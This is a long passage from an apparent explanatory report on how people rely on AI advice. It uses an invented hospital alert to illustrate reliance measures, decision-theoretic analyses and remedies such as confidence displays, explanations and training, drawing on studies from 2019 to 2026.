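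The small change also doesn't prove that the nurses ignored the evidence. Each nurse answers about eight warnings in four weeks, of which one or two would be false on average at the old accuracy and about three at the new. If the false alarms fall at random, about 21 of the 50 nurses will have seen no more than two since the update, and will have no reason to think anything has changed. About 15 will have seen four or more. If those 15 lowered their ratings by an average of a third of a point and the other 35 didn't change theirs, the overall average would fall by 0.1. The researcher should therefore compare the nurses who saw many false alarms with those who saw few, although with groups this small she could detect only a large difference.

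The managers would have learned much more by adding one question to both surveys: "Out of 100 warnings, how many do you think are right?" Suppose the nurses' average answer was 78 before the update and 76 after it. Their average would have been 2 points too low at first and 11 points too high four weeks later, so their beliefs about the alert's accuracy would have become badly calibrated. The managers would still not know whether the nurses were accepting more wrong warnings. A nurse who believes that 76 warnings in 100 are right may still examine every patient before she calls a doctor, and the managers would need a record of her decisions to find out.

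## Measuring whether operators rely on advice when they should

To find out whether nurses accept wrong advice, a hospital has to compare their decisions with the alert's advice and what happened to the patients. Asking nurses how much they rely on the alert is a weak substitute. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated reliance on an AI system explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with its advice.

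A record of decisions can mislead too, because a nurse who does what the alert advises might have done so anyway. Many researchers therefore ask operators for a decision before showing them the advice.

### Deciding once or twice

In the two-step procedure, a participant studies a case, makes a decision, sees the system's advice, and then decides again. This procedure comes from research on how people use advice from other people. In the one-step procedure, the participant sees the case and the advice together and decides once.

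Suppose the invented hospital tests its alert on 200 past cases. Each of its 50 nurses reads the records of four patients and answers yes or no to the question "Will this patient deteriorate within 24 hours?" The nurse then sees the alert's yes or no and answers again. The hospital knows what happened to every patient, so it can score both the advice and the decisions against the correct answer, called the ground truth.

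| Who was right at first | Cases | What the nurses did next | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 112 | Kept their answer | 112 |
| Only the alert | 48 | Switched in 30, held firm in 18 | 30 |
| Only the nurse | 28 | Switched in 14, held firm in 14 | 14 |
| Neither | 12 | Kept their answer | 0 |
| Total | 200 | | 156 |

The nurses alone were right in 140 cases, or 70%. The alert alone was right in 160, or 80%. (This figure covers both its warnings and its "no" answers, while the 80 in 100 from earlier sections covers only its warnings.) After seeing the advice, the nurses were right in 156 cases, or 78%, so the alert helped them, but they would have done slightly better by copying it every time. If they had chosen the right answer whenever they and the alert disagreed, they would have been right in 188 cases, or 94%. In the other 12 cases, both were wrong.

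If the hospital had used the one-step procedure and got the same final answers, it would have known only that the nurses agreed with the alert in 168 cases and were right in 156. It would not have known that they had already reached the same answer themselves in 124 of those 168 cases. A separate group of nurses working without the alert could show how accurate nurses are on their own, but not which decisions the advice changed. The log on a real ward has the same limitation, because it records that a nurse accepted a warning but not what she would have done without it.

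### What each measure counts

Most of the usual measures are fractions that differ in which cases they include. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for several of them.

| Measure | Formula | Invented result | Needs a first answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | final answers that match the advice / all cases | 168/200 = 84% | No |
| Switching | changes to match the advice / cases where the first answer and the advice differ | 44/76 = 58% | Yes |
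| Over-reliance | final answers that follow wrong advice / cases with wrong advice | 26/40 = 65% | No |
| Under-reliance | final answers that reject right advice / cases with right advice | 18/160 = 11% | No |
| Relative AI reliance | changes to right advice / cases where only the advice was right | 30/48 = 0.625 | Yes |
| Relative self-reliance | right first answers kept / cases where only the first answer was right | 14/28 = 0.50 | Yes |

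Agreement and switching don't account for whether the advice was correct. Nurses could score 100% on both by following an alert that was always wrong, so neither measure can show whether reliance is appropriate.

The same is true of weight of advice, which researchers use when the answer is a number:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a nurse estimates a patient's risk at 30%, the alert gives 70% and she revises her estimate to 50%, the weight is 20/40, or 0.5. The experiment on algorithm appreciation described earlier used this measure. For yes-or-no answers, the weight is either 0 or 1, and its average over all disagreements is the switching rate. An average weight of 0.5 could mean either that every nurse moves halfway or that half the nurses ignore the alert and the rest copy it. The weight is undefined when the first answer and the advice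 are the same.

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) introduced relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance because the older error rates include cases in which the advice changed nothing. In 12 of the hospital's 26 cases of over-reliance, the nurse had made the same mistake before she saw the alert, so the alert failed to correct her but didn't mislead her. Schemmer and colleagues see an ethical difference between failing to correct someone and misleading them, and they exclude every case in which the person's first answer and the advice agree.

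Researchers need both relative measures, because a nurse who always switches has a relative AI reliance of 1 but a relative self-reliance of 0, and a nurse who never switches has the reverse. The two scores add up to about 1 for anyone who switches at random, however often they switch. A sum clearly above 1 is therefore evidence that people can tell good advice from bad. The hospital's nurses have a sum of 1.125, because they switched in 62.5% of the cases where the advice was right and 50% of those where it was wrong.

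This comparison casts doubt on how Schemmer and colleagues interpret their experiment. They paid about 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, using the two-step procedure. The group that received advice without explanations had a relative AI reliance of 30% and a relative self-reliance of 72%. The researchers took the 72% to mean that people could recognise wrong advice to a high degree. But this group switched almost as often when the advice was wrong (28% of cases) as when it was right (about 30%). They seem to have stuck to their first answers without telling good advice from bad, and their accuracy fell slightly after they saw the advice, from 55.5% to 53.9%.

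The hospital should be cautious about its sum of 1.125. Even if nurses could not tell good advice from bad, a difference as large as the one between 62.5% and 50% would occur by chance about three times in ten. The margin of error on the relative self-reliance of 0.50 is 18 percentage points, because only 28 cases count towards it. To reduce the margin to 10 points, the hospital would need nearly 700 cases in total. It cannot rate individual nurses, because each disagreed with the alert only once or twice.

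### Three views of the same decisions

Researchers have not agreed on which of these measures shows appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured it through behaviour, most of them published between 2023 and 2025. They found three competing views:

- The traditional view, in 10 studies, compares the final decision with the advice. Following right advice and rejecting wrong advice are appropriate, whatever the person thought first.
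- The appropriateness view, also in 10 studies, is that of Schemmer and colleagues, and counts only cases in which the first answer and the advice differ.
- The dominance view, in 2 studies, asks whether the technology's influence on people helped or harmed their decisions.

According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), the dominance view uses odds ratios rather than proportions. Its labels can also confuse readers. When a nurse gives up a wrong answer to follow correct advice, this counts as "beneficial over-reliance" under the dominance view, although she has not over-relied in the usual sense.

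The choice of view can change which problem a hospital thinks its nurses have. On the traditional view, the invented nurses accepted 65% of wrong advice and rejected only 11% of right advice, so over-reliance looks like by far the greater problem. The gap is much smaller on the appropriateness view, where they wrongly switched in 50% of the cases where only they were right at first, and wrongly held firm in 37.5% of the cases where only the alert was right. They also lost more right answers by holding firm (18) than by switching (14). A hospital that saw only the 65% might train its nurses to be more sceptical and lose more right answers than it gained.

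Schemmer and colleagues also propose a test for the group, in which reliance is appropriate if people with advice are more accurate than either the people or the AI alone. The invented hospital fails this test, at 78% against 80%. The test is useful for deciding whether a system is worth having, but it describes behaviour poorly. Nurses who handled every disagreement the same way could pass with one alert and fail with another, only because the second alert was more accurate.

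The numbers in these studies are also a weak guide to what an experienced hospital nurse would do. In 20 of the 22 studies, the participants were novices, usually crowd workers or other lay people. Seven studies used a simulated AI system instead of a real one, and nearly half gave people tasks unrelated to what they knew. Raees and Papangelis also found little research on how reliance changes over repeated use. Their review can show which measures researchers use, but it included only studies that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, so its counts don't describe research on AI advice in general.

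Twenty of the studies asked participants for a first answer and four used the one-step procedure, including some that used both. Accuracy was the most common measure, used in 16 studies. Thirteen studies measured over-reliance but only eight measured under-reliance, so readers could get the impression that people mainly err by accepting too much advice.

### The wrong rate or the wrong cases

Experiments often find that people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. This suggests that they should follow the advice more. Yet when researchers count errors in the traditional way, they often find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people should follow it less. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that these findings conflict because the traditional count combines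 two problems: following advice too often or too seldom, and following it in the wrong cases.

To separate these problems, Guo and colleagues use decision theory, the mathematical study of how to choose well under uncertainty. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person goes with the AI when it disagrees with them. In the hospital this is the switching rate, 44 out of 76. They then compare the person's actual score with three others:

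- The baseline is the better of the person alone and the AI alone. In the hospital it is the alert's 80%.
- The benchmark is the expected score of someone who makes the best possible use of the available information to choose between the two answers. It is 94% if the information is always good enough to show who is right.
- The best score at the actual rate is what such a person could achieve if they had to switch exactly as often as the real participants did. If the nurses' 44 switches had all been among the 48 cases where only the alert was right, and they had held firm in the other 32, they would have been right in 184 cases, or 92%.

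The losses are the distances between these scores, as shares of the possible gain over the baseline:

reliance loss = (benchmark − best score at the actual rate) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (best score at the actual rate − actual score) / (benchmark − baseline)

For the nurses, the reliance loss is (94 − 92)/(94 − 80), or 0.14, and the discrimination loss is (92 − 78)/(94 − 80), or 1.00. The two losses add up to more than 1 because the nurses scored below the baseline. Of the 32 right answers the nurses missed, they lost 4 by switching too rarely and 28 by switching in the wrong cases.

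If the nurses had switched at the same rate but at random, they would have been right in about 76% of all cases. They were actually right in 78%, a gain of only 2 points. Switching at the same rate but perfectly distinguishing right advice from wrong would have gained 16. The hospital should therefore concentrate on helping nurses recognise wrong advice rather than on making them generally more or less trusting.

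These figures assume that the records contain enough information to settle every disagreement, which is seldom true. For example, the only useful clue may be whether the patient's readings were up to date.

| Readings in the invented disagreements | Cases | Alert right | Nurse right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to date | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Late | 26 | 8 | 18 |
| Total | 76 | 48 | 28 |

The best policy is for nurses to follow the alert when the readings are up to date and keep their own judgment when the readings are late. This would settle 58 of the 76 disagreements correctly and give an overall accuracy of 85%, which replaces 94% as the benchmark. The best score at the nurses' actual rate is then about 83%. Discrimination is still the larger problem, but the nurses fall 7 points short of the benchmark rather than 16.

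If nothing indicated whether the nurse or the alert was right, the best policy would be to switch every time, because the alert is right in 63% of disagreements. The nurses' switching rate of 58% would be far too low, although it was almost perfect when the records settled every disagreement. So a hospital cannot say how often nurses should follow an alert until it knows what they can find out about each case.

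The benchmark is also hard to estimate when every case is different. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper limit by treating each answer in the sample as if it could be predicted from the details of the case, which is how the hospital gets 94%. For a lower limit, they group similar cases, find the best choice for each group, and test those choices on data they set aside. If the hospital reports only the upper limit, its nurses will look worse than they are.

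Guo and colleagues applied their method to three earlier experiments. In one of them, published by Bansal and colleagues in 2021, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law-school admission test with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Bansal's team suspected that explanations failed to help because they caused over-reliance. Guo's team confirmed that people followed the AI more than was ideal, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from choosing the wrong questions on which to accept advice.

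In another experiment, by Lai and Tan in 2019, people looked for fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was consistently better at it than they were. Even someone who made the best use of both answers would have gained little over the AI alone, so the experiment was poorly suited to studying whether people and AI can do better together. Calculating the baseline and benchmark in advance could have shown this.

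Appropriate reliance can rise even if people get no better at telling right advice from wrong. When advice is usually right, people can improve their score just by following it more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points, but there was no evidence that they helped people distinguish right advice from wrong. Participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

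The method of Guo and colleagues covers only a choice between two answers, so it doesn't suit a nurse who can settle on a figure between her own and the alert's. Discrimination loss also has more than one cause, since a nurse may misjudge either the alert's chance of being right or her own. And a change that reduces one kind of loss will probably affect the other. But unlike the simpler fractions, the method works with any scoring rule, so if the hospital considers a missed patient ten times as bad as a false alarm, it can build that into the scores.

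### What the participants knew

Someone who takes an umbrella after a forecast of heavy rain has decided sensibly, even if the day turns out dry. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) uses a similar example to argue that researchers should judge a decision against the best response to the information the person had, rather than against the outcome. Experiments therefore need to give participants enough information to work out, at least in principle, what the best response is.

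Hullman and colleagues checked 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. In 39, the task had a right answer that participants could not be sure of, and in all 39 the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of these studies gave participants enough information in at least one version of the experiment. Another 4 described their instructions too vaguely to tell whether they did. In 25 of the 39, the researchers scored participants' answers by a different rule from the one they had used to pay them.

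Scoring rules matter because they change which decision is best. In one of the paper's examples, a traveller decides whether to book a flight that may be delayed. If she books, she gains 50 cents when the flight is punctual and loses a dollar when it is delayed. If she doesn't book, she loses 50 cents when it is punctual and gains 80 cents when it is delayed, so she should book only if the chance of a delay is below about 36%. A traveller who turns down a flight with a 40% chance of delay has decided well, but a researcher who only counted correct predictions would usually mark her as wrong, because the flight will probably leave on time.

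Nurses in the invented study could have the same problem. On the ward, a nurse may call a doctor about a patient with a 20% risk of deteriorating, because missing a deteriorating patient is much worse than a false alarm. If she answers "yes" for such patients in the study, the hospital will mark her wrong four times out of five. If the alert also said "yes" on those cases, the hospital will record over-reliance. The hospital should tell the nurses beforehand how many of the 200 patients deteriorated, how accurate the alert was on these cases, and whether a missed patient counts for more than a false alarm.

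Once participants have this information, researchers can look for the cause of a poor score. Hullman and colleagues distinguish four sources of loss. A nurse may start with a mistaken idea of how common deterioration is, misread the display, give the advice too much or too little weight when estimating the risk, or judge the risk correctly and still choose the wrong action. Each would need a different remedy, although a nurse who misunderstood the instructions could show signs of all four.

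The accuracy that participants experience should also match what researchers tell them. In many of the studies, researchers told people how accurate an AI had been in earlier tests, then showed them cases on which its accuracy was different. In Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, the AI was 86% accurate overall but right on only half of the reviews shown, because the researchers wanted enough examples of wrong advice. They did not tell participants how accurate it was. On those reviews, people were slightly more accurate than the AI, so keeping their own answer was a reasonable default, and it seems harsh to call that severe under-reliance.

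### How a first answer affects the second

The two-step procedure can change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. A nurse who has just answered "no" may stick to that answer to avoid looking inconsistent, and researchers will overestimate her under-reliance. She has also had to examine the case for herself, which she might not have done if the alert had sounded first. Researchers may then underestimate how much she over-relies on alerts when working on the ward.

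In the third experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, Fogliato and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's recommendation straight away, while others made a prediction before seeing it and then revised their answer. Fogliato's team found no clear difference in accuracy. The reanalysis found that people who answered first had a lower reliance loss, meaning they followed the advice at closer to the ideal rate, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first apparently didn't help them recognise when the AI was wrong. Some designers require a first answer to reduce over-reliance.

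A hospital whose alert interrupts nurses before they have looked at the patient should be wary of applying two-step results to the ward. It could randomly assign half of its nurses to give their own answer before seeing the alert and half to see the alert first, then compare how often each group agrees with it. If the rates are similar, the first answer probably makes little difference. However, with 200 cases in each group, the hospital could reliably detect only a fairly large effect, such as agreement of 84% in one group and 95% in the other.

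Another option is to separate the two answers in time. Guo and colleagues describe a design in which people judge 20 cases alone, then judge the same 20 again with advice. People are less likely to remember and defend their first answers this way, but they may change their minds simply because they are seeing a case again. Including a few cases without advice in the second round would show how often this happens.

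### When the truth is late, missing or altered

All the measures except agreement, switching and weight of advice require ground truth. The invented study has ground truth because the hospital used old cases. On the ward, the nurses' decisions affect what the hospital can find out.

Suppose a nurse accepts a correct warning, a doctor treats the patient, and the patient recovers without getting worse. The record may look exactly like a false alarm, and the hospital would count the nurse's good decision as over-reliance. If she dismisses a warning and nobody examines the patient again that day, the hospital may never learn whether she was right. The hospital's records will therefore be most informative about warnings that nurses accepted, and relative self-reliance will be especially hard to estimate because it depends on wrong warnings that nurses rejected. The hospital could have a second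 nurse examine a random sample of the patients whose warnings nurses dismissed.

Whether an alert counts as correct also depends on the time limit the hospital sets. If a patient gets worse 26 hours after a warning, the alert is wrong under a 24-hour limit but right under a 48-hour one. The hospital should choose the limit before it looks at the results, and then check whether a different one would change its conclusions.

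Mistakes in the ground truth usually make people look worse at telling good advice from bad than they are. If the hospital had recorded the wrong outcome in a random 10% of the 76 disagreements, the gap between the nurses' switching rates for right and wrong advice would shrink from 12.5 points to about 10. Two doctors could review each case independently, and the hospital could report its results with and without the cases on which the doctors disagree.

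Raees and Papangelis point out that researchers have mostly studied classification tasks in which people accept or reject an answer, but the output of generative AI often has no single correct version. A nurse who receives a language model's summary of a patient's notes may keep two sentences, correct a third and add a fourth, so she has neither accepted nor rejected the summary as a whole. Researchers could score each factual claim in the summary separately, but they would still need a way to count any important fact that the summary left out without the nurse noticing.

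### Decisions that are not well defined

Benk and Sokol (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. They argue that calibrating trust, and measuring it by whether people follow correct advice, suits only what decision theorists call small-world problems. In these, people know the possible states of the world, the options and the consequences, and either know the probabilities or could in principle find them out. In a large-world problem, some of this is unknown or unknowable, and people may not be sure what they want.

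Their example is a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail in fog, with a storm coming. A decision-support tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which it is. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. She followed correct advice, so by the usual measures she relied on the tool appropriately. But the tool only compared the lengths of the paths, and she might have done better to ask whether to wait, turn back or call someone with more experience.

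Benk and Sokol say that calibration assumes three things. Someone has to know whether the advice was correct. The standard for judging it has to stay the same, although working with an AI may change what a person wants. The decision has to have fixed goals and options. They also point out that relying on advice is only one way to handle uncertainty. People can also follow a rule, take a small step and see what happens, or delay the decision.

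They apply this objection to both decision-theory papers. They think the method of Guo and colleagues works only once somebody has settled what the decision is about. They agree with Hullman and colleagues that many experiments are badly specified, but object to treating all research outside the decision-theory framework as merely descriptive. Doing so, they say, would exclude the decisions that matter most.

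Hullman and colleagues had answered part of this in advance. They use a mathematical ideal of rational choice as a fixed point for comparison, because without one, researchers have no grounds for calling a decision bad. They don't claim that people are rational or ought to imitate the ideal. Researchers can study what people value, or show that an AI system raises accuracy, without defining a best response, but they can't conclude that participants decided badly by a standard nobody told them about. Vague experiments don't capture the variety of people's real goals either, since participants' answers may differ only because they made different guesses about what the researchers want. Hullman and colleagues argue that anyone who rejects decision theory as the standard should defend another one just as rigorously.

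This reply is convincing about experiments, but it doesn't make large-world decisions easier to measure. Benk and Sokol would judge the process instead, by whether a person framed the decision in a way that reflected their goals and chose a suitable strategy. They offer no way to score this, and admit that most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success. Both sides agree that a bad outcome doesn't prove a bad decision.

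A hospital makes both kinds of decision. Whether a patient will deteriorate within 24 hours is defined well enough for all the measures in this section, but whether to call a doctor may not be. Suppose the alert correctly warns that a dying patient is getting worse, and the nurse dismisses it because the patient has asked for no further treatment. If the hospital compares her logged response only with the patient's condition, it will record under-reliance even though she did the right thing. To avoid this error, the hospital needs to record why she dismissed the warning and have a clinician review such cases separately.

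## Changing how operators rely on advice

A hospital whose nurses accept wrong advice from an alert system can change what the alerts show, when they appear, or how nurses learn to use them. Many remedies make people follow all advice less often, which reduces over-reliance but also leads them to reject correct advice. A remedy improves appropriate reliance only if people get better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. The best-known experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly used systems that gave a single prediction or choice. Researchers have since tried most of these ideas with language models.

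### Showing how sure the system is

A confidence score is meant to show operators which advice to doubt. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to guess whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with the help of an AI's prediction. People who saw the AI's confidence followed its predictions more when confidence was high and less when it was low, but their decisions were no more accurate. The researchers concluded that better calibrated trust isn't enough, because people also need information the AI lacks. A nurse who learns that an alert has low confidence gains little if she can't judge the patient's condition any better herself.

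A misleading confidence score can do harm. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave people advice on logic puzzles and varied how well its stated confidence matched its accuracy. High confidence led people to accept wrong advice, and low confidence led them to reject right advice. The hospital should therefore check that warnings marked 90% are right about 90% of the time before showing nurses the number.

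Language models express confidence in words as well as numbers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that people overestimated the accuracy of a model's answers when they read its usual explanations, and that longer explanations made people more confident without making the answers more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, people estimated accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The wording ranged from "I am not sure the answer is A" to "I am sure" (UC Irvine, 2025).

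Another approach is to mark the doubtful parts of an answer. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) found that colour-coded highlighting helped people notice errors in answers from a search tool based on a language model. But people can also rely on the marks instead of checking. In the experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), marking individual uncertain words made people agree with the AI more, and marking uncertain relationships between pieces of information made them consult outside sources less. A nurse might similarly assume that someone has verified every unmarked sentence.

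### Explaining the advice

Explanations should help people notice when an AI's answer is wrong, because the reasons given for it may be visibly flawed. Bansal and colleagues tested this in 2021 with the law-school questions described earlier and with reviews that people classified as positive or negative. The AI's advice improved people's performance, but adding explanations didn't improve it further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

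*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) similarly found, in an experiment with 308 people, that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave its sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself.

Explanations have worked better in some other experiments. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that on logic questions, a language model's explanations led to higher accuracy than expert explanations or displayed probabilities, and helped people recover from errors. The same did not hold for visual puzzles. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports a fact-checking experiment in which explanations did not increase over-reliance, and people used the accompanying evidence to spot misleading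 explanations.

One possible reason for the difference is that people could check these explanations. A reader can follow a logical argument line by line or compare a claim with the evidence beside it. But if the invented alert includes the explanation that a rapid pulse suggests an infection, the nurse can't tell from that sentence whether the sensor has slipped.

### Making people think before they see the advice

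Some designers delay advice or require people to do something before they see it, a remedy called cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions in 2021. About 200 people, advised by a simulated AI, chose which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to click to see it. Taken together, these three groups accepted wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice and an explanation immediately.

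However, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The remedy also helped people who enjoy demanding thinking more than people who don't. If the hypothetical alert made nurses wait 30 seconds before each of its 100 weekly warnings, the delays would total only 50 minutes. But nurses who resented the wait might find a way to avoid it, and 30 seconds would be far too long for a patient who had stopped breathing.

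### Making advice cheaper to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that people often over-rely on AI because checking its advice isn't worth the effort. They ran five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's mistakes easy to see. Explanations had little effect when checking them took about as much effort as solving the maze. Paying people more for right answers also reduced over-reliance.

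This may explain why Kim and colleagues' sources helped, since a source gives the reader somewhere to check. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies and similarly found that explanations were often not enough to make decisions more accurate, while greater effort to verify advice made people less complacent. The maker of the invented alert could show the reading that caused each warning, the time a nurse or monitor took it, and the previous reading. A pulse that jumped from 85 to 220 in a minute would quickly suggest a loose sensor. But this can't help with the 10 patients the alert misses each week, because nurses have no warning to check.

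Making advice easier to check doesn't always make people check it better, though. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment in which people saw a model's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Other participants answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers. They showed no such difference, but on questions the model got right, they did about 8 points worse than people with no help.

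### Three remedies compared

Few researchers have tested several remedies on the same people and tasks. For *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), Bo, Wan and Anderson recruited 400 people online to answer two hard law-school admission questions and estimate the number of beans or sweets in two jars. Participants answered first on their own and then with advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. For the law-school questions, the researchers made half the advice wrong.

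One group saw ordinary advice. A second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it, and a third saw it with low-confidence words highlighted in red or pink. The fourth read an argument that only implied the answer.

| Law-school questions | Followed right advice | Did not follow wrong advice | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 44% | 1.10 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 1.27 |
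| Highlighted words | 52% | 62% | 1.14 |
| Implied answer | 58% | 63% | 1.21 |

The percentages use Schemmer and colleagues' two relative measures, so a sum of about 1 again means people couldn't tell right advice from wrong. All three remedies reduced over-reliance on these questions, though the reminder's effect was only borderline statistically significant. Highlighting and implied answers may also have made people reject right advice more often, but those differences could be due to chance.

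Only the reminder improved the ratio that Bo and colleagues use for appropriate reliance, which is the rate of following right advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice. The evidence that such a simple remedy works is weak. Across the two tasks, the researchers made 12 comparisons between the ratio with a remedy and the ratio with ordinary advice. Only this one was statistically significant (p = 0.04), and one such result in 12 could easily be due to chance. The remedies also made no clear difference to final accuracy. A nurse who has seen the same reminder on 100 warnings will probably stop reading it, a risk the researchers acknowledge.

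The other two remedies took more time. In the jar task, people given implied answers spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time spent on their first answer, as people given ordinary advice. All three remedies also made the advice seem less helpful. On the law-school questions, people's confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected advice than after they made the right choice. A hospital therefore shouldn't use nurses' confidence to judge whether a remedy has worked.

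### Second opinions and practice with errors

A second adviser who disagrees with the first may prompt an operator to check. Lu, Wang and Yin tested this in three experiments published in 2024. When people always saw a second opinion beside the AI's advice, they accepted less wrong advice but also rejected more correct advice. The effect was the same whether the second opinion came from a person or another AI. When people could choose to ask another person, over-reliance sometimes fell without people rejecting more correct advice.

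A second AI also provides less evidence than it seems to if both systems make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examines this problem in language models that judge other models' answers. The judges' errors overlap partly because the models share training data and methods. Suppose the invented hospital buys a second alert, and each alert is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 4% of cases, and they would be right 94% of the time when they agreed. If both were wrong in 12% of cases, they would be right only 86% of the time when they agreed, and a nurse who treated their agreement as near proof would be overconfident.

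Training can let operators experience the system's errors before those errors have real consequences. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 people managed a simulated industrial process with a system that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked the system more thoroughly afterwards, but not thoroughly enough to remove the risk.

Early errors may also make people less willing to rely on a good system. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) had people sort simulated security alerts with an AI's help. They report that people who met misleading recommendations early kept overriding the AI after it became more accurate. But they also say everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so they can't have compared people who met early errors with people who didn't. The participants may have differed in how they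 reacted to the same errors.

Nurses in training should know how common the errors are. If a trainer shows them 20 past warnings, including 10 false ones picked to illustrate late readings, they could conclude that half of all warnings are false. Trainers should also test what nurses have learned rather than ask whether the course helped. In 2026, MIT News described research in which some people who judged news with an AI's help felt they were improving while they got worse.

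### When two are worse than the better one

Even if a remedy helps, people using an AI may do worse than the AI alone. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, people's accuracy on the law-school questions rose from 36% to 46% with the advice, but the advice was right 50% of the time.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages, measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples.

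| People with AI, compared with | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone, all tasks | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, when choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, when creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, when people are better | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
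| The better of the two, when the AI is better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The loss is clearest when people choose between options, as they do in most decision support. The gain for creative tasks could be chance, because only 34 results covered them.

The last two rows show the largest difference. In one set of experiments, people working alone correctly told fake hotel reviews from genuine ones 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. With pictures of birds and an AI that was also 73% accurate, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

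Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average, though a few designs may still have worked. Comparing the human and AI together with whichever did better alone is also slightly unfair to the combination. Scores are noisy, so the higher of the two solo scores was probably raised a little by luck.

A later synthesis covers generative AI and draws on almost entirely different studies. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find the papers and extract 1,955 results from 420 of them. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Its confidence interval overlaps with that of the 2024 estimate, so there is no good evidence that the loss has grown.

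Combinations of people and AI did better when the two handled different parts of a task. Explanations were also associated with larger gains over people working alone, unlike in 2024. Both findings are exploratory, and studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The researchers themselves checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so the agents may also have made mistakes that went unnoticed.

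### Why calibration expires

An update to an AI system can suddenly make what operators have learned about when it fails out of date. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues showed in 2019 that an update can make an AI more accurate and still make people's decisions worse if the AI starts to fail on cases where they have learned to trust it.

Suppose the hypothetical nurses have learned exactly which 40 of 200 cases the old alert gets wrong. They follow the alert in the other 160 and decide those 40 themselves.

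| Invented cases | Old alert right | New alert right | Nurses right before | Nurses right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 that nurses leave to the alert | 160 | 140 | 160 | 140 |
| 40 that nurses decide themselves | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| All 200 | 160 (80%) | 170 (85%) | 190 (95%) | 170 (85%) |

The alert improves by 5 percentage points, but the nurses' decisions get worse by 10. Bansal and colleagues proposed measuring an update's compatibility, the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. In this example, compatibility is 140 out of 160, or 88%. A maker can train the new version to avoid errors the old version didn't make, though this may make it somewhat less accurate overall.

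The hospital could use the following routine for each update:

1. Before release, run the old and new versions on the same past cases. Count the new errors by ward, type of patient and age of the readings.
2. Show nurses examples of what has changed, including warnings they can now trust more.
3. Ask nurses how many warnings in 100 they think are right on their ward, both before the update and four weeks after.
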